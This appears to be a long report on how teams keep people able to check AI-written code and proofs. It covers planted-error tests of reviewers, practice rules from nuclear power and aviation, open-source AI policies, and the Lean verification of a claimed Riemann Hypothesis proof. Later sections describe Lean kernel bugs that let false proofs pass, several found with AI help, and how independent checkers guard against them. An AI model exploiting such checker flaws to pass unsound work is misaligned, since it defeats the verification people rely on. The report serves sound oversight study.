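Suppose the reviewers catch 50% of errors without the checker and 91.1% with it, at a 5% false-alarm rate both times. Their d′² rises from 2.71 to 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. If the checker's own d′² is 6.25, the reviewers are making full use of it. If they catch only 79% with its help, it adds only about 3.3. The shortfall could come from automation bias or from the reviewers and the checker detecting the same things, and the test doesn't show which.

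A checker that gives only a pass or a fail may also leave out useful information. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one AI reviewer accepted 28 wrong patches but described the defect in 16 of those reviews. A person who read only the verdict would have missed all 28. If people normally see the whole review, the team should score all of it, including the comments.

Scoring the checker alone also shows whether its d′ has fallen on cases from recent work. If it has, the checker may no longer work properly on the kind of code the team now writes, even though it still runs and reports results. The team can then start treating it as failed.

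### Choosing the errors to plant

A test score applies only to the kinds of error that the team planted. In an experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed code with bugs that broke industry-specific rules. One program called for aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of flights passed their limits, although either should have been enough. The detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% across functions, and the functions at 100% contained clues in the code itself. A team that had planted only the bugs in those functions would have concluded that its reviewer caught every bug.

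In one case, the reviewer raised a plausible concern that wasn't the real bug, so the team should give credit only when a reviewer identifies the actual error. For mathematicians, a good error to plant might be a missing assumption in a formal statement, such as the assumption that a number isn't zero, since competent people are known to miss these omissions.

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to produce such errors. The team can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce errors unlike those an AI system makes. It can also reuse real AI mistakes that people have already corrected. These are more realistic, but there may not be many, and they include only mistakes that somebody caught.

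How the team introduces the test also matters. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which describes a similar test of AI judgment in science, compares a neutral request with an instruction to look for errors. People, too, may search harder when they know there are errors to find. The team can avoid this by planting a few errors in ordinary work, as long as someone keeps a list of them and removes every one before the work is used.

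### How many cases are enough

With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ at about 0.25 for a team that catches half the errors. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a measured detection rate of 50% could therefore reflect a true rate of roughly 30% to 70%. With 400 clean cases instead of 100, the standard error would be 0.16. The extra clean cases help this much because 100 produce only about five false alarms, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well.

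A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases can show that a team with a d′² of 2.71 is far short of the 8.56 it needs to catch 90% of the faulty ones, but it is too imprecise to show whether reviewers are slowly getting worse. In the simulation, a team that stops practising loses 0.37 from its d′² in the first period, which is less than half the standard error of about 0.8. For even a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant drop, the team would need over 3,500 faulty cases and as many clean ones in each test. It would do better to wait longer between tests and combine the results of many reviewers.

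Very small tests can't show much. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared ways of running AI code review on eight cases with planted defects. With so few cases, even a method that did better than another on five and worse on none would not have reached the usual standard of statistical significance.

Even 200 cases, at 20 minutes each, would take one reviewer about 67 hours, and twice that to do the test with and without the checker. A large software company could divide the cases among its staff and measure an average. A group of four mathematicians couldn't test itself this way on full proofs, but it might manage with short lemmas or formal statements.

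The test also measures only skill. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends asking whether reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to make an independent judgment, and whether they are protected from organisational pressure. A reviewer with an excellent d′ may not stop a faulty release if their manager can overrule them or gives them too little time to read it.

### What the model assumes and what nobody has estimated

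Gan and Gan's formula for d′ assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for faulty and sound work. Their calculations also assume that people and tools provide independent evidence, which may not hold if an AI reviewer and a human reviewer rely on the same mistaken document. A team can check both assumptions against its own test results. The simulation also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. In practice, a major change to the software could break the checker and introduce errors at the same time, leaving reviewers to find those errors in unfamiliar code without a working checker.

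The model covers errors the team has named in advance and interruptions the team has noticed, but not errors that nobody thought to plant or that no person could recognise.

Nobody has measured how quickly people who check code or proofs lose that ability, how much a given amount of practice restores, or how long new training takes to work. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) notes that a recent survey of office workers over two periods recorded only whether they felt their skills had declined.

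In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) give rates of loss for four other areas, including 2% a week for colonoscopy and 0.2% a month for flying. They fitted each rate to a single published result and admit that this leaves "zero degrees of freedom", so the fit can't test the model. The colonoscopy result may not reflect a loss of skill. If these rates applied to Gan and Gan's measure, a team three months from getting help would need to exceed its required capability by about 30% at the colonoscopy rate, but by less than 1% at the flying rate.

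Estimates of how much work people should keep doing themselves differ just as widely. Park and colleagues calculate that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves much of people's capability. Bauer calculates that to keep their skill constant, people must do 75% of the work themselves in software and 92% in radiology, and that the share rises as AI becomes more reliable. With Bauer's software figures, cutting the AI's failure rate from 30% to 3% would raise the share to about 97%, because Bauer assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. Planted errors would give them more failures to learn from, and Gan and Gan allow training to replace routine work entirely, so 97% is hard to justify as a target.

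Gan and Gan propose a study that could partly answer this question. Teams would receive a new checking tool in random order. Researchers would test how well each team finds errors unaided, before and after it gets the tool, and record how much it practises. Randomly chosen teams would also get extra training. If unaided scores held steady even as teams practised less, the skill loss assumed in the model would be weak for that task. If scores fell only in teams without the extra training, teams could keep the tool and add the training.

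## Which working practices keep people able to check?

Until someone runs a study like the one Gan and Gan propose, teams have to choose their working practices on weaker evidence. Regulators in nuclear power and aviation, which both rely heavily on automation, require people to practise.

### Reactor operators and airline pilots

Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a licensed reactor operator in the United States to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, about 11% of a full-time job. Operators who work fewer shifts must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a tour of the whole plant, before they can resume.

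Ordinary shifts give little practice at emergencies, so operators also take written examinations and an annual operating test. They must practise up to 12 kinds of operation every year and up to 15 more every two years, depending on the plant's design, unless the regulator has approved a different training programme. These include a loss of coolant, a loss of electrical power and a fault in an automatic control system. Operators can practise on a simulator if it behaves like their own plant and has a similar control layout. They retrain if the tests show a weakness.

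US airline pilots have a simpler rule. According to Gan and Gan, they can't serve unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly in the past 90 days. This guarantees some recent practice at landing, but it does less to maintain the mental skills that Casner and colleagues found to be weakest.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has also tried to persuade airlines through a non-binding safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). According to the magazine *Flying*, the FAA had found an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand, and warned that using the autopilot doesn't reinforce manual skills. The business aviation association NBAA (2013) told its members that the FAA recommended crews switch the autopilot off when their workload was low.

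Three years later, government auditors asked whether pilots were flying by hand more often, and found that the FAA couldn't tell. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) covers nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only two of the nine analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these told its pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said the pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such conditions.

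Tests often didn't measure how well pilots could fly manually, because pilots were allowed to use automation during them. One pilot who conducted tests for the FAA told auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making a mistake while being graded. Programmers would probably do the same with an AI assistant, so a test of unaided skill has to explicitly prohibit it.

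Asking people how much they practise isn't a good substitute for measuring it. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs, on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4.

The auditors recommended that the FAA develop measures of how well pilots monitor their instruments, and standards for whether they get enough manual practice. The FAA refused to base training on such measures. On manual flying, it pointed to a new rule that would require airlines to train and test pilots on hand-flown arrivals and departures. The auditors replied that the FAA hadn't shown this would be enough, and left both recommendations open. In a later safety alert, which was still only advisory, the FAA (2022) listed the 2013 alert as related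 guidance and asked airlines to include the new alert's content in their policies, training and proficiency checks.

The compulsory rules apply to every licensed operator and airline pilot, so there is no obvious comparison group to show how much skill they preserve. The best support for them comes from studies of practice in general. Gan and Gan cite simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), which found that pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann also found this relationship. Gan and Gan also cite research by Arthur and colleagues (1998), which found that unused skills fade faster when they are mental or demand accuracy than when they are physical. Checking a proof or a program is mental work that demands accuracy, so checkers may need to practise more often than pilots do.

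### Small changes

Software has no equivalent of an operator's licence, so teams and open-source projects make their own rules. One of the simplest is to keep each change small. A reviewer can ask what every line of a 50-line change is for, but is likely to skim a 5,000-line change. A small change also helps the person submitting it, who can understand all of it and learn from the reviewer's comments.

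LLVM is a widely used collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* advises newcomers to start with contributions small enough to understand fully. If reviewing a change would take more effort than the change is worth to the project, the policy recommends making it smaller or simpler.

Dividing the work so that each part makes sense alone takes time. A fault in how the parts fit together may also not show in any single part. For example, one change might record transactions in local time and another might sort them by that time. Each looks reasonable, but together they put transactions in the wrong order on the night the clocks go back.

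Splitting code into small changes doesn't reduce the total reading either. At ten seconds a line, 1,000 lines take nearly three hours to read, whether they arrive in one change or twenty. If reviewers' capacity for careful reading is as fixed as it seemed at the company that He and colleagues studied, a team also has to limit how much code it accepts. LLVM gives no figures on whether its advice has improved checking.

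### An owner who can explain the change

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells contributors to submit only what they understand and can defend. Maintainers can ask for a fuller explanation to make sure that a contributor knows how the code works. If contributors can't defend their code, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* adds that an AI system may not sign off a change. A person must review all the AI-written code, sign off the change and take full responsibility for it.

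Jynn Nelson, who wrote the AI policy for the Rust programming language's main repository, says in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) that a polished and well-tested pull request no longer shows that someone put effort and understanding into it. Reviewers therefore need another way to find out whether the author understands the code. They can ask the author something the code doesn't answer directly, such as why the program retries three times and not ten.

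Some contributors paste the reviewer's questions into an AI system and post its answers, which Nelson calls a waste of everyone's time. An author can also memorise an explanation that AI wrote. None of these projects requires a live conversation, which would be hard to arrange among volunteers around the world. A team that works together could ask the author to explain the change in person with the AI system closed.

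This practice uses up much of the time AI saves. If an AI system writes 1,000 lines in a few minutes, the owner still needs hours to understand them. A little evidence that the effort helps people learn comes from the two engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked for code and then asked questions about it.

An author who can explain a change may still be wrong about it. Voevodsky could presumably have explained his 1992/93 paper better than anyone else, but one of its key lemmas was false. A team mainly learns from an explanation that somebody will be able to investigate later problems, as long as that person stays on the team.

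### People writing the specification

Programmers who write down what the code must do before AI writes it have to decide for themselves how to handle the awkward cases. For example, a programmer who has written down the century rule for leap years can check the program against it, while one who starts from finished code may never think to check the year 1900.

The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* bans AI-written documentation, apart from trivial edits. The ban includes "safety comments", which explain why a risky piece of code is safe to run and what that depends on. Nelson says the policy is meant to ensure that people have a mental model of the code, not just working code. LLVM accepts AI-written documentation if the contributor checks and edits it first.

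Writing a precise specification can take longer than generating the program with AI. People also make mistakes in specifications, as the *Annals* dataset showed, so a team still needs someone else to check the programmer's specification. Writing specifications by hand probably helps people keep the skill of reading them critically, but neither project has measured this.

### Scheduled practice without AI

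A software team could set up its own version of the reactor simulator with fairly little effort. It could take a bug it fixed a year ago, restore the faulty version, and give a programmer the original user complaint. The programmer would look for the cause without AI, then compare their answer with the actual cause. The Claude Code bug from March 2026 would make a good exercise because the first complaints gave little hint that idle sessions were the cause.

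None of the Rust, LLVM or Linux policies schedules time for practising without AI, though some Anthropic engineers said they occasionally did a task by hand to keep their skills up. The web guide *Skill Atrophy* argues that developers need regular exercise to stay sharp, but cites no data. Half a day of practice every two weeks would take 5% of a programmer's time, or the equivalent of one full-time job across a team of 20.

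The evidence comes from other professions. Besides the studies of pilots, Gan and Gan cite a 2011 study by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation combined with deliberate practice taught doctors specific skills better than traditional clinical training. This suggests that exercises can replace some routine work, but they may not cover the same range of cases.

The exercises also have to be unpredictable. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a 2013 NASA study that compared how pilots responded to the scripted emergencies common in airline training and to less predictable ones. The study found that what pilots learn from the scripted version may not carry over well to real flights. Similarly, programmers who know that every exercise contains a memory leak will get good at finding memory leaks, but not necessarily other errors. A team could seed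 the exercises with several kinds of errors, which would also show whether people were improving.

### Rotation

Rotation means moving people between parts of the code so that more than one person understands each part. It addresses the loss Rohde describes, where no one at a company still knows why a system works as it does.

People who have just moved to a new part of a project are slower and miss things their predecessors would have noticed. They also start to forget the part they left. If a programmer spends three months on each of six parts, 15 months pass before they return to the first one. Nuclear regulators, who are much stricter, license a reactor operator for only one facility and require operators who have fallen behind to do their 40 supervised hours in the position they will return to. A programmer who alternates between two parts, and keeps reviewing changes to both, might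 forget less than one who moves through six.

A related idea is to make more people take a turn at checking. Gan and Gan describe how ICLR, a large machine learning conference, began requiring people who submitted papers to review others. Submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the rule didn't cover area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number rose by only 31.9%, so each handled 14.1 submissions on average, up from 11.6. The figures don't show how many errors the new reviewers caught.

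### Work that teaches beginners

Many open-source projects label some easy bugs as suitable for newcomers. LLVM forbids all contributors, including experienced ones, to use AI to fix its bugs with this label. These bugs usually aren't urgent, and the project would rather leave one open for a while than lose a chance for somebody to learn the code.

Zig, the programming language that Bun was originally written in, goes further and bans AI-written code and prose. Its *Code of Conduct* even prohibits using AI to correct spelling or translate. The essay *Contributor Poker and AI* gives the project's reasons. Experienced members spend time helping newcomers with imperfect work because some will later become trusted contributors, so the project is betting on the person rather than their first change. Willison explains in a summary of the argument that reviewing even a perfect AI-written change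 does nothing to produce such contributors.

That probably overstates it, because a newcomer who used AI for part of a change can still learn from a reviewer's questions. A total ban also turns away correct fixes. But good evidence supports the general idea. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study and the students with an unrestricted AI tutor both did worse in later tests than people who had learned without AI. The tutor that withheld answers didn't cause this harm, so beginners may not have to give up AI completely. A team could let a junior programmer ask an AI system what an error message means but not ask it for the fix.

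The main drawback is the demand on senior people's time. A junior programmer may spend two days on a bug that AI could fix in ten minutes, and then need an hour of someone else's help.

### How four open-source projects differ

| Project | May AI write code? | Who must understand it? | Rule that protects learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust Project | Only if a reviewer agrees in advance, with tests and disclosure, and normally not in critical code | Author and reviewer | People must write the documentation |
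| LLVM | Yes, if a person reviews it first, and labels it if AI wrote much of it | Author | No AI on bugs set aside for newcomers |
| Linux kernel | Yes, with disclosure, but a maintainer may refuse it | Author | None in its AI guidelines |
| Zig | No | Not applicable | The ban itself |

Rust's unusually detailed rules cover its main repository, which had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson announced the rules in August 2026. Under these rules, an AI review can't replace a human one, and reviewers can't block a change because of an AI comment unless they endorse it. This should reduce automation bias a little, because reviewers have to form their own view of each problem the tool reports, but it doesn't help with problems the tool misses.

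The Rust Project also limits the share of merged pull requests that AI creates. If AI created more than half of those merged in a six-week period, the project stops merging new AI-created ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below half. The limit is meant to stop AI from overwhelming the codebase or becoming compulsory in practice. It may also keep people practising, but the project doesn't claim that 50% is enough for that.

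Some Rust users think the policy goes too far. In the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, one sympathised with reviewers who receive a flood of poor work but objected that the rules presume AI-assisted contributions to be inferior. That description is fair, since the policy holds AI-written code to a higher standard than other code. The case for this is that AI makes it easier to write tests and to produce plausible but faulty code.

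All these rules depend largely on honesty. Rust's policy states that many of its clauses are unenforceable and that it aims to make people choose between following the rules and knowingly breaking them. The Linux rules came out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin offered to write them down but didn't commit to enforcing them.

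Even when contributors honestly disclose their use of AI, the record can be lost. In July, Brauner (2026, *coding-assistants*) proposed shortening the label on AI-assisted Linux changes so that it no longer named the model. According to the accompanying message, at least one maintainer was removing these labels before accepting changes. If other maintainers do the same, it will be hard to find out later whether AI-assisted changes had more faults.

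None of the four projects has published evidence that its rules keep people competent. Rust intends to collect some. It labels AI-written pull requests and asks whether the people who submit them are learning and whether they come back. A higher return rate won't necessarily mean that people are learning, because it will also rise if the rules drive away people who would have contributed only once.

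### Mathematics

Mathematicians have recommendations but few binding rules. In September 2025, about 60 people from ten countries met in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics, and a smaller group then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The declaration holds authors solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments, whatever tools they used. To help reviewers, it recommends that authors disclose those tools, give precise references and provide formal proofs where feasible.

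Professional organisations could set standards for results that automated tools produce. Suggestions include a description of the central argument written by a person, formal verification when appropriate, and outside review before submission. The description would do most to keep people able to check results, because a person has to understand the argument to write it. Asking a programmer to explain a change serves the same purpose for code. Both requirements are weakened by the fact that an AI system can draft the explanation.

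The International Mathematical Union and Jeremy Avigad's institute at Carnegie Mellon University have endorsed the declaration, and over 4,400 people have signed it. The institute calls the declaration's recommendations "intentionally modest". Alper and colleagues warn that AI often threatens students and early-career mathematicians most, and that automation could permanently destroy some understanding of the field. But they don't recommend any change in how departments teach or examine students.

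Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, has set up a website where people can check AI-produced proofs together. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes how readers would point out gaps, repair them, note when a result is already known and eventually certify a proof. The site could give separate credit for generating a proof, checking it and making it understandable. It would also record failed attempts so that others needn't pay for the same computation again.

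Trombetti calls the work of making a proof understandable "humanization". He imagines a mathematician turning 50 pages of AI output into five that others can learn from and reuse. This would be excellent practice for the mathematician, who has to decide which steps matter and understand why they are true. But it is slow, and mathematicians have little reason to do it unless hiring committees and journals value it. Trombetti's proposal to credit this work separately addresses that problem.

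He has already posted AI-written papers that claim to solve open problems in group theory, without checking every detail himself. LLVM calls unreviewed AI work sent to volunteers an "extractive contribution", because it takes more of reviewers' time than it is worth. ProofForum avoids part of this problem, because its readers choose to be there and know what to expect. But posting a badly written proof there won't make it easier to follow, and readers gave up on many of OpenAI's manuscripts.

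Trombetti also asks how graduate students will learn group theory if many of the newest arguments exist mainly as enormous formal proofs. A department could adapt software practices by setting aside some problems for students to solve without AI, as LLVM does with easy bugs, and by testing whether students can find the false step in a proof. Osano argues that judging a proof takes much the same competence as writing one, which suggests that students need both kinds of exercise, though nobody knows the right balance.

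### What EU law requires of the people who oversee AI

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act also rely on people being able to check what AI does. They apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so they don't cover every team that uses AI to write code. As Gan and Gan summarise them, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

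Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage if an automated component became unavailable. A company might therefore appoint someone well qualified who then does no unaided work for five years, whereas an American reactor operator who did the same couldn't keep an active licence for more than a quarter.

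Making people aware of automation bias may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. An organisation that wants evidence that its overseers are competent could adopt three requirements from nuclear power: a minimum amount of practice, a regular test, and retraining for anyone who fails.

### Ranking the practices by evidence

The table lists the software practices from best to least supported.

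| Practice | Best evidence that it keeps people able to check | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving beginners work without AI answers | Two randomised experiments, with programmers and with mathematics students | They tested people soon after learning, not years later |
| Scheduled practice without AI | Studies of pilots, and of simulation in medical training | It comes from other professions |
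| An owner who explains the change | Two engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment | Tiny group that chose its own method |
| Small changes | Signs that reviewers have a limited capacity for careful reading | It says nothing about keeping a skill |
| People writing the specification | None | Not applicable |
| Rotation | None | Not applicable |

Only the first two practices have reasonably good support, and nobody has shown that either keeps experienced programmers able to find errors. The other four, like the proposals for mathematics, are only plausible. Rotation is last because it could leave people with too little practice on any one part of the code.

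A team can try the practices that take less effort before better evidence is available. Asking authors to explain their changes takes little effort if they understand them, and if they don't, the team needs to know that. Regular exercises and protected work for beginners take more effort, so a team should measure whether they help. The auditors' experience with the FAA suggests starting with a record of how often people work without AI, because otherwise nobody will know whether a new policy has changed anything.

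## What does a machine-checked proof establish when nobody can read it?

Practice keeps people able to check work that is short enough to read. In November 2026, mathematicians received a proof of the best-known open problem in their field. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. Experts on Lean declared it correct a day after it arrived.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

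In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. Mathematicians use the function to study how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis after about six weeks of work. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous statement in an easier area. Alpöge replaced Stepanov's calculus technique, which fails for whole numbers, with a sequence of transformations, and Claude determined how long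 the sequence had to be.

Alpöge published no written proof, because the machine-generated draft was over 250,000 pages long and he considered it unreadable. He admitted that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026). He also warned that his description of Claude's parts "might make zero sense", and said the Lean code should settle any doubt.

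Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market the day before, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, so outsiders had an extra reason to want a check that didn't depend on trusting the company. By 21 November, the communities that develop the Lean language and its Mathlib library had provided one, certifying both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

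The communities applied four criteria from a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog dated 12 November, three days before Alpöge's discovery, so nobody wrote them to suit his proof. Buzzard also had some experience checking machine-written proofs. In September, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checks himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But mathematicians had already accepted Andrew Wiles's proof of that theorem for about three decades, whereas the Riemann Hypothesis had no human proof.

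### The statement

The first criterion is that the formal statement is the real Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib defines the hypothesis in a single line of Lean, which makes a claim about every complex number s. The line has three conditions and a conclusion:

| Part of the line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | The zeta function is zero at s |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s isn't one of −2, −4, −6 and so on |
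| `s ≠ 1` | s isn't 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | Conclusion: the real part of s is 1/2 |

The natural number n starts from 0, so the second condition has n + 1. The number 1 is an exception because the zeta function has no value there. Every function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib has to define a value for the zeta function at 1.

Even the 1 / 2 at the end can be misread. In Lean, 1 / 2 is 0 for natural numbers, because division rounds down. Here the real part of s is a real number, so 1 / 2 means one half. A reader who doesn't know this can't be sure the line puts the zeros in the right place.

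Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined this definition long before Alpöge needed it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project it came from. In December 2025, Jason Rute, a former mathematician, opened an online discussion called *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. In that discussion, Elliot Glazer remarked that people had probably scrutinised the definition thoroughly by then. He imagined a website where anyone could paste in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and learn whether it worked.

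This criterion rules out a valid proof of a different theorem. It also covers the definitions the line relies on, because a wrong definition of `riemannZeta` would change the meaning of everything that uses it.

### The library and what it proves

The second criterion is that the library compiles, meaning Lean processes every file without an error. Sutherland (2026) kept a public log of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Dozens of other people reported the same result and obtained the same export, a file that records every definition and proof. ENTER.CO reports that one rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the export.

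This excludes proofs that don't run, which Rute says are common from AI systems and amateurs. But a file can compile without proving anything, because a Lean user can write `sorry` in place of a proof and Lean will accept it, normally with a warning. In April 2025 a reader found that some published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were false, because a bug in an old version of Lean had inserted `sorry` without a warning.

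To rule this out, Sutherland listed the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the proofs use. A placeholder would show up on that list. The library's five main theorems, the Riemann Hypothesis and four related results, use only Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function.

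The third criterion is that the code proves the statement in Mathlib. An author could give the name `RiemannHypothesis` to an easier claim, or put contradictory assumptions above the theorem, from which anything follows. To rule out such tricks, community members wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and gives the statement without a proof. Two independent programs, comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, then compared this statement with the one Alpöge's library proves, and the two were identical.

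### The checkers' verdicts

The fourth criterion is that the proof is valid. The volunteers ran most of these checks on the export rather than the original Lean files, because those files can contain programs that run while Lean processes them. The export contains no runnable code, so malicious code in the original files can't interfere with the checker. Sutherland's log records the status of the checks at 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

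| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Each of the 175,187 files | Accepted all |
| nanoda | Whole export | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, latest version | Whole export | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Each of the 175,187 files | Accepted all, five of them only after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| Lean's official kernel | Whole export | Still running |
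| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Whole export | Declined |

"Declined" doesn't mean that the older versions found a mistake. They didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses.

The communities' statement the next day lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but ENTER.CO reports that two runs of that kernel on the export were unfinished on 22 November. Perhaps someone else's run had finished sooner. The discrepancy matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted all the files one at a time.

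Anthropic made both the system that helped find the proof and Claude Code, which Sutherland used to run his checks. He published the files with instructions, and anyone with a large enough machine can run the fastest check in a few minutes. Anthropic's double role would be a weakness if other people had to take his word for the results. Techno-Science's *Una IA resuelve la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

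The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but a machine check alone doesn't meet its conditions. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the proof.

### How a kernel checks what nobody has read

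A kernel can check an argument that even its discoverer hasn't mastered, because it works one step at a time. In Lean, for example, a proof that every even number has an even square is a function that takes a proof that a number is even and returns a proof that its square is even. Applying this function to a proof that 6 is even gives a proof that 6² is even.

The kernel only has to confirm that the second proof establishes what the first one requires. If the second proof showed only that 6 is positive, the kernel would reject the step. A long proof contains many such steps, so checking it takes more time but no more insight. The check is also the same no matter who or what wrote the proof. In their lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) therefore call the design a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

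The kernel must also check that 6² and 36 are the same number before it can accept the same proof as showing that 36 is even. Deciding whether two expressions are equal in this sense can take a lot of computation, so programmers look for shortcuts. They also have to write rules for every kind of definition a user might introduce, and they can make mistakes in either task.

### Kernel bugs that people found with AI

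A kernel that accepts one proof of a contradiction can be made to accept any theorem, because everything follows from a contradiction. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI help. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

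Kumar's code contained no placeholders, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the code exploited a fault in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, a complicated kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

The release notes for Lean 4.32.1, 4.32.2, 4.33.1 and 4.34.0 (2026) describe this bug and four others that could make Lean accept a false theorem. The table's last column shows whether nanoda, a separately written kernel, would have stopped each false proof.

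| Fixed | Found by | Fault | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | A malicious program running alongside the kernel could trick it | Not reported |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar | Incomplete checks on nested definitions | Not the same bug, but Kumar got past it through another one |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | The answer to an equality question depended on earlier questions | Rejected |
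| 21 August | Selsam, in the same way | A malformed expression bypassed a safeguard | Accepted |
| 21 August | Selsam, in the same way | An overflowing counter corrupted memory | Not affected |

In all these cases, people were looking for bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The three August bugs also require deliberately constructed input. But the danger is greater in a library of 17 million lines than in a short one, because nobody is likely to notice one strange definition. Alpöge's library uses Lean 4.33.1, which already had the fixes for all five bugs.

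Lean can also show misleading results when its kernel is sound. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marks as correct. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts parts of a text, and it was still present in version 4.33.1. Nanoda is written in Rust and doesn't use that function. Someone who relied on the editor's marks for Alpöge's proof would therefore have had weaker evidence than the volunteers did.

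### Why use several checkers?

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that cross-checking works because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. The bugs from 2026 only partly support this. Of the four bugs with a reported result, nanoda, a second checker, would have caught two. It had the third bug itself, and Kumar got past it on the fourth by exploiting a separate nanoda bug in the same proof. Nanoda's developers had only just fixed that separate bug, so if a team had been using a slightly old copy, both checkers would have accepted the proof.

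A second checker seems to help most when it does the work in a different way. The equality bug let someone construct a false rule for reasoning by induction. According to Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the official kernel derived the same false rule again when it checked the export, but kernels that independently construct such rules rejected it. In earlier cases too, a new method found errors that repeated checks had missed.

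People have now written many more checkers. Breitner reports that a public testing site for Lean kernels has 36. A team doesn't need all of them, but it should choose ones that don't share code or methods, and keep them up to date.

### A checker with a proof of its own

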